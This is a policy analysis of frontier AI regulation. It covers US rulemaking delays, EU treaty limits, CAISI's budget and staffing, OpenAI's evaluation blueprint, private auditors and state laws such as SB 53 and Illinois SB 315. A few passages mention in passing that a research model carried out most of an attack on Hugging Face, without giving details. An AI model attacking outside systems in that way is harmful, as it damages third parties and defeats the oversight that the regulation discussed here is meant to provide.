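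Speed may be a greater problem. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important draft regulation. Public comment takes 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and the final White House review can take another 90. Together these steps can add up to seven or eight months, or a year for a complex rule, not counting the time to draft the rule and respond to comments. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has been halving in about the same time.

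Congress could shorten the process or exempt the regulator from parts of it, and agencies can skip public comment in an emergency. Courts accepted the emergency exception for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates, issued more than a year after the September 2001 attacks. But skipping comment makes mistakes more likely, and Khan sees open consultation as a protection against undue influence by industry.

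Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, is a smaller obstacle. Mark and Scher call the concerns negligible, but advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that already holds a licence normally has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only applied. In June, a letter ended Anthropic's right to serve its foreign customers, and Bullock complains that this happened without due process. The hearing in the FRONTIER Act would be a considerable improvement.

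### The limits of the EU's power

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it. The AI Act rests mainly on a power to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. That power suits product law well. If France and Germany had different rules for saws, a manufacturer might need two designs, and a single European rule would remove that obstacle.

In 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising. The court held that the treaties gave the EU no general power to regulate the market, and that a law must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or significant distortions of competition. It found that banning cigarette advertisements on parasols and ashtrays did neither.

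The court has been more generous to the EU legislature in later judgments. It upheld a narrower advertising directive, a ban on selling a type of oral tobacco, price caps on mobile roaming, and emergency powers for an EU agency to restrict the short selling of shares. An EU licence to release a model would probably be lawful, since it would replace up to 27 national licences.

The EU would find it harder to justify requiring a licence to train a model that nobody will sell. It could argue that developers would otherwise move to the member state with the weakest rules, but it would need to show that national laws were likely to diverge. This difficulty also helps to explain why the AI Act's duties are so closely tied to placing a model on the market. If the Commission fined a developer over an experiment it never meant to turn into a product, the developer could argue on appeal that the Act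 does not apply and, if it does, that the EU had no power to pass it.

National security is another limit, because the treaties leave it to the member states. The EU can still make rules for ordinary businesses even if those rules have some effect on security, but a regime aimed mainly at military threats would be vulnerable to legal challenge. The treaties contain a power to fill gaps of this kind, but using it requires the agreement of every member state and the European Parliament.

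Politicians can also undo a law that has survived the courts. Biden's reporting rule lasted 15 months, whereas the EU's old product liability directive has been in force since 1985. But even long-established regulation can change, as American reactor builders have found since 2024. The EU also postponed its high-risk AI rules, despite having modelled them on long-established product laws.

### Staff, money and pay

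When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, CAISI had about $15 million for the budget year, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Congress provided $10 million of this, and the rest came from a loan. Weeks later, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure still did not have access to Mythos.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. The president requested $27 million for 2027, in a budget prepared before Mythos. Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year.

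IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025, and estimates the full cost of each employee at about $350,000. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. Leading developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares. CAISI can exceed the federal limit only for some senior posts.

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more resources, with £66 million a year and priority access to a large public computing programme. Most of its salary offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to a job advert copied by Jobs Radar. IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million if the United States devoted the same share of government spending to testing AI as Britain does.

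| | Staff | Yearly budget | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety | Part of the Commission's budget | Contract specialists start at roughly €50,000 before allowances |
| CAISI (US) | Money for about 28 at full cost | $10 million | Normally up to about $195,000 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 |
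| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | About 2,800 | Just under $1 billion | Similar to the normal federal scale |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 30 employees for each of the country's 94 operating reactors, although some of those employees oversee nuclear fuel, hospitals and industrial radiation sources. An AI regulator has far fewer companies to oversee, but their products change much faster.

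Suppose five leading developers each release four important models a year. If each of the 20 evaluations takes 13 days, the length of GPT-5.6's limited preview, one team needs 260 days and has little time for anything else. If each takes 30 days, the maximum under the June order, the total is 600 days and the regulator needs at least two teams. Testing every model before internal use as well as before release, as the SAFE AI Act would require, could double the work.

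The British experience suggests that this is manageable for an agency with enough staff. DSIT, the government department that includes the AI Security Institute, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by early 2026, about one a month since it opened in November 2023. The figure doesn't show how thorough the tests were. In July, the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones could understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator short of money might therefore meet its deadlines with tests that fail to detect dangerous capabilities.

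Bullock wants Congress to start building federal capacity now, because no agency can acquire it in the few months after a crisis begins. He also thinks federal agencies are far better equipped than states to write and run complicated rules. That is true of the Commerce Department as a whole, but CAISI's present budget makes it a poor example.

### A gate that opens by itself

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI was ready. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

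Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI can test only one model at a time, taking 13 days for each. Three developers submit models on 1 March. CAISI finishes the first on 14 March and the second on 27 March. The third developer may release its model on 31 March, after only four days of testing. It can do so without a full evaluation because its model was last in the queue, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Developers would also learn to submit at busy times to avoid full evaluations.

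Khan observes that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded, and describes the evaluator as a government testing team combined with a disclosure rule. Disclosure may work for many risks, since few companies want to publish a warning they have ignored, but it is much less useful against an irreversible catastrophe.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that if a missed deadline kept models off the market, an underfunded or hostile agency could stop a company's business by doing nothing. OpenAI also wants Congress to give CAISI money, flexible hiring rules and secure computers before the duty begins. But the blueprint would keep the automatic release even if Congress later cut CAISI's budget.

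Drug regulation has tried a middle course. Slow reviews were costing American drug companies money, so in 1992 they agreed to pay fees in return for target dates. The FDA hired more reviewers and became much faster. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before those deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but the study is still a reason not to assume that decisions made on time are sound.

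Khan suggests a limited extension when the evaluator is late. In the example, an extra ten days would let CAISI finish the third model on 9 April. Legislators could allow one such extension and then require CAISI to give reasons or release the model. This would limit delay and still give CAISI a realistic chance to finish.

The blueprint has another gap that became more obvious in July. Its duty to report dangerous model behaviour applies only to deployed models, which would leave out the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The blueprint calls for outside assessors to examine internal use periodically, but periodic assessments would not give prompt warning of dangerous behaviour.

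### Government testers or private auditors

OpenAI would have CAISI certify private organisations to carry out those periodic assessments. Khan questions whether this is necessary. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check. There are only about five leading AI developers, so officials could assess them directly, perhaps sooner than they could create a market of private assessors. Officials could also more easily use classified information about weapons and hackers.

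ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* takes a similar view. Because no private market for such checks exists yet, the government would do them at first and gradually hand them over if competent firms emerged. The government would still approve the firms and keep the power to act when they failed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, accepts that companies hold much of the expertise but argues that public bodies should be able to verify their claims, and that California must strengthen its pool of evaluators.

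Product law has relied on private checkers for decades, with some discouraging results. From 1997, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hid this from inspectors during announced visits. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. A French appeals court later held TÜV liable for negligence.

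The EU responded with stricter rules for medical devices, including unannounced inspections, and required notified bodies to apply for approval again. Too few qualified in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 and 2028. This shortage occurred in an industry that already had dozens of notified bodies. A law that required certified AI assessors by a fixed date could easily run into the same problem.

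Under Illinois's new AI law, companies pay their own auditors. Bullock expects this to lead to a race to the bottom, with auditors competing to cause their clients the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be under similar pressure. A regulator could relieve it by collecting a fee from every developer and paying the assessors itself.

The same fees could pay for government testers. Split among five developers, IFP's $84 million would be about $17 million each, which they could easily afford. The NRC raises money in much the same way. An agency that depends on fees might treat developers as customers, but a fixed annual charge would at least not depend on any particular result.

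Government testers can lose their independence too. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it is supposed to control, does not require bribery. CAISI has to recruit from the few companies whose employees know how to test frontier models, and some recruits will expect to go back. OpenAI proposes temporary tours of duty in government without mentioning conflicts of interest. Khan recommends that staff stay out of cases involving former employers and wait before returning to industry.

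There are so few experts that avoiding such links altogether would be impractical. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead a policy team at OpenAI. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

Companies can also influence the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Excluding developers would be foolish, since they have the data, but whoever designs the measure largely decides how much danger it shows. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final version to the public body.

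Political pressure is currently the more visible threat to CAISI. In June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its director lost the job in April, within days of being hired. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now also runs the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

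Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress its findings to suit technology companies. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI's proposal to make developers publish CAISI's findings would help, although the developers would presumably decide what to redact. A statute could instead require CAISI to publish a summary and give the full report to the relevant committees of Congress.

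## What legislatures have been willing to pass

No American legislature has passed a law that requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The three states that have passed laws on these models since 2025 require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Legislators first considered stronger rules but dropped most of them.

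### California's two bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Senator Scott Wiener steered to passage in August, would have set safety rules for AI developers without requiring a licence. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. From 2026, an auditor would have examined compliance every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train such a model.

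The bill's central rule would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke this rule. Although the bill covered only frontier models and applied before training, it left the first judgement of risk to the developer, as product-safety law does with makers of ordinary products such as toasters.

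Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would miss smaller, specialised ones and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk environment. This is close to an argument for regulating uses, as the EU's high-risk rules do. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener replied that Newsom's message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

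A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power, regardless of how customers use them, so those objections probably weren't decisive. The bigger change was that the law demanded less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July draft, called the new approach "light-touch". The draft didn't ban risky releases or require developers to be able to shut a model down. The committee proposed yearly audits from 2030, late enough for an auditing industry to grow, but the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators later deleted even those.

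Newsom could also cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June by experts he had convened after the veto. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach but did not endorse any bill. The state Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states.

### New York and Illinois

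New York weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after legislators passed it in June 2025. The original version would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the highest fine fell from $30 million to $3 million. The act also lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

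Virginia scaled back its proposal further. Early versions of a 2026 bill would have licensed independent verification organisations. The version that passed instead requires a commission to study the idea, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

Illinois was the exception. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A company that followed a weak safety framework could still pass, because the audit tests compliance and not whether the models are safe. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House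 110 to 0, according to anintent (2026), which credits NBC News.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
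| Highest penalty for one violation | 30% of the cost of the training compute | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Official permission before release | No | No | No | No |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows that the three laws that passed share a template. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53, and define a catastrophe in almost the same words.

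The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The institute generally favours free markets, so its approval suggests that this kind of law has support well beyond the safety movement. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, disagrees and put the RAISE Act on a list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy.

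### The price of overriding the states

Opponents of state regulation want Congress to replace it with a single national rule. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) responds to Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework and argues that a federal law must override the states because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. This argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier models, where the three state laws are nearly identical.

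Congress first considered blocking state laws without putting much in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt also failed, as Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that defends many state AI laws. President Trump promised a national standard in a December 2025 executive order, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework of policies it considered "minimally burdensome" to companies.

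The Great American AI Act, a draft that three Democrats and three Republicans released in June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, licensed verifiers would have examined the largest developers twice a year, which no state required, and CAISI would have received $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. But the draft was weaker than state law in places. It would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents, five times as long as New York and Illinois allow.

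Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state law into a ceiling. His group had already bought advertisements against the idea in Massachusetts, the home state of Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead sponsors.

The FRONTIER Act of July narrowed the override of state law to a few subjects but did not tie it to the new federal duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, states might still be barred from writing their own. Trahan's later revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all leave stronger state laws alone.

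Pre-emption probably became harder to win support for because states had passed their own laws. No state had a frontier law in 2024, but by the summer of 2026 any Democrat who supported an override had to explain why constituents should give up a law that had already been enacted. Without pre-emption, though, companies lose a major reason to want a federal bill.

### Congress after the midterms

Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill in September. Yet in early December, the only Senate bill among the three leading proposals was the MONITOR Act, from a Democrat.

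On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that goes much further than licensing. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress has not yet passed even a requirement to publish a safety framework, so a ban looks unlikely.

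Democrats won both chambers in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races still undecided. The current bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors must reintroduce them in January. Democrats can then hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help, but they need 60 votes, and so at least five Republicans, to get most bills through the Senate. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which with everyone voting means every Democrat plus 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators.

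A federal frontier law is therefore more likely than it was, but a licensing law would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The election result is also a weak mandate for licensing. WilmerHale's lawyers found that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills near data centres and children's use of chatbots. Addressing those concerns does not require licensing frontier models.

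### What the polls asked

Polls find large majorities for regulating AI, but most questions are too broad to show whether respondents would prefer a law like SB 53 or a licensing regime. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, cites British polling in which 78% thought the government should regulate AI, 89% wanted an independent regulator, and 85% wanted stronger laws. Ritchie gives neither the full wording nor the sample sizes. Someone satisfied with published frameworks could have said yes to at least the first and third questions.

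In a 2025 YouGov poll of about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for strict rules, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Support for outlawing AI smarter than humans was lower, at 60%. The question about proof didn't mention any downsides. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so a strict version of that law would ban new models, which many of the 87% may not have had in mind.

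Gallup asked roughly 3,100 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is good evidence that Americans would tolerate a slowdown as a side effect of safety rules, but the question didn't cover whether they wanted a slowdown for its own sake or whether officials should approve each model.

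Both polls were conducted before the incidents of 2026, which may have raised support. Even so, people who favour a licence in a survey can still base their vote on other issues, such as the price of electricity.

### Companies, campaigners and open models

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023. The company opposed SB 1047 the next year, arguing that Congress should set such rules. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By 2026 the company supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states develop a common framework and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. The blueprint would add a federal evaluation that could not block a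 release.

Anthropic was more favourable to state laws from the start. After SB 1047 was amended, it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it endorsed SB 53. In Illinois, both companies did not join the technology lobby in opposing the audit bill. Neither now proposes that developers should normally need a licence.

Developers who publish their weights objected in particular to how SB 1047 treated fine-tuned copies. The bill counted a copy that someone else had fine-tuned as the original developer's "derivative", unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company such as Meta would therefore have had to consider, before publishing a model, whether a stranger could cheaply remove its safeguards. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the researcher Fei-Fei Li were among the bill's critics, according to Engadget's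 *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A common complaint about the duty to shut a model down was overstated, because the duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. But the worry about derivatives was reasonable, and it applies with more force to licensing, because an official who cannot recall published weights has good reason to refuse permission to publish them.

Safety groups have moved the other way. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 in 2025. In September 2026 they and the Institute for Family Studies were among 20 organisations that warned the Senate in a letter that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have the government set those standards and would require developers to disclose material changes within four business days.

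ARI wants states to keep full authority until Congress enacts a strong framework. After that, it would protect states from federal interference only on subjects other than cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control, so it might accept a federal override on those three. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the June draft but called its auditing regime "aggressive" and a danger to trade secrets. A bill strong enough for ARI would probably be harder for NetChoice to accept.

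### Europe passed more, then postponed it

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Its high-risk rules were easier to pass because they followed a pattern that ministries, manufacturers and standards organisations had used for years. Most providers would check their own systems, so member states did not have to create a licensing authority. Companies also benefited because one set of rules would let them sell in 27 countries. The chapter on general-purpose models, which had no familiar template, came closest to collapsing in the final negotiations.

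Political support for regulation then weakened. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. Businesses also had a practical reason to complain, because standards were late. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how international meetings on AI also turned from safety towards investment and national sovereignty. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, whereas the duties on frontier models had begun on schedule. The high-risk rules had been easier to agree because they followed a familiar template, but the template did not make them easier to put into practice.

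Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won a large majority, so it had the votes to pass a law. But ministers delayed a bill in 2025, reportedly to stay close to the Trump administration, and had still not fulfilled the promise in the summer of 2026. They have since declined to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and are considering narrower measures.

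Ritchie, a Labour supporter, wants the British government to enforce safety commitments that most frontier companies have made voluntarily, including testing before release. The AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to submit a model or fix a problem. Companies might stop cooperating with the institute if its findings could lead to penalties, so Ritchie would keep the regulator separate from the institute and limit what the two can share. That might reassure companies, but the regulator would then need its own testers, and there are few to hire.

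### Incidents, and whether weak laws lead to strong ones

The strongest state law was not a response to the attack on Hugging Face. Illinois legislators passed it in May, and Pritzker signed it the day before OpenAI resumed the test that led to the attack. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April may have influenced the legislators, but both chambers were nearly unanimous in passing a law that requires paperwork and an audit from developers.

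Since the attacks, politicians have proposed much more. The June draft in Congress relied on audits, fines and injunctions, whereas all three leading bills in December would let officials stop a model. The federal government's intervention against Anthropic in June probably contributed to that change. *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September policy leaders from California, New York and Illinois called for developers to agree on the pace of development with policymakers, and for outsiders to verify that they kept to it. But no American legislature has passed a stronger frontier law in response to the attacks. Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by July, so their 2027 sessions will be a better test of what they are willing to pass.

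Legislators who want more than transparency have to decide whether to accept a weak law first. The states give them some reason to think a stronger one can follow. Audit requirements failed in California and New York, then passed in Illinois within a year, once developers were already preparing to publish frameworks that an auditor could check. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says it should not be "the final chapter". American drug law also began by requiring manufacturers to notify the regulator and later required approval, although that change took 24 years and the thalidomide disaster.

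The danger is that Congress could copy the common template and override the states, as OpenAI's strategy could allow. No state could then go beyond the template as Illinois did. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some of their duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois added the condition that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as its own. This stops a weaker federal standard from replacing the Illinois audits by default, but it cannot stop Congress from overriding the Illinois law outright.
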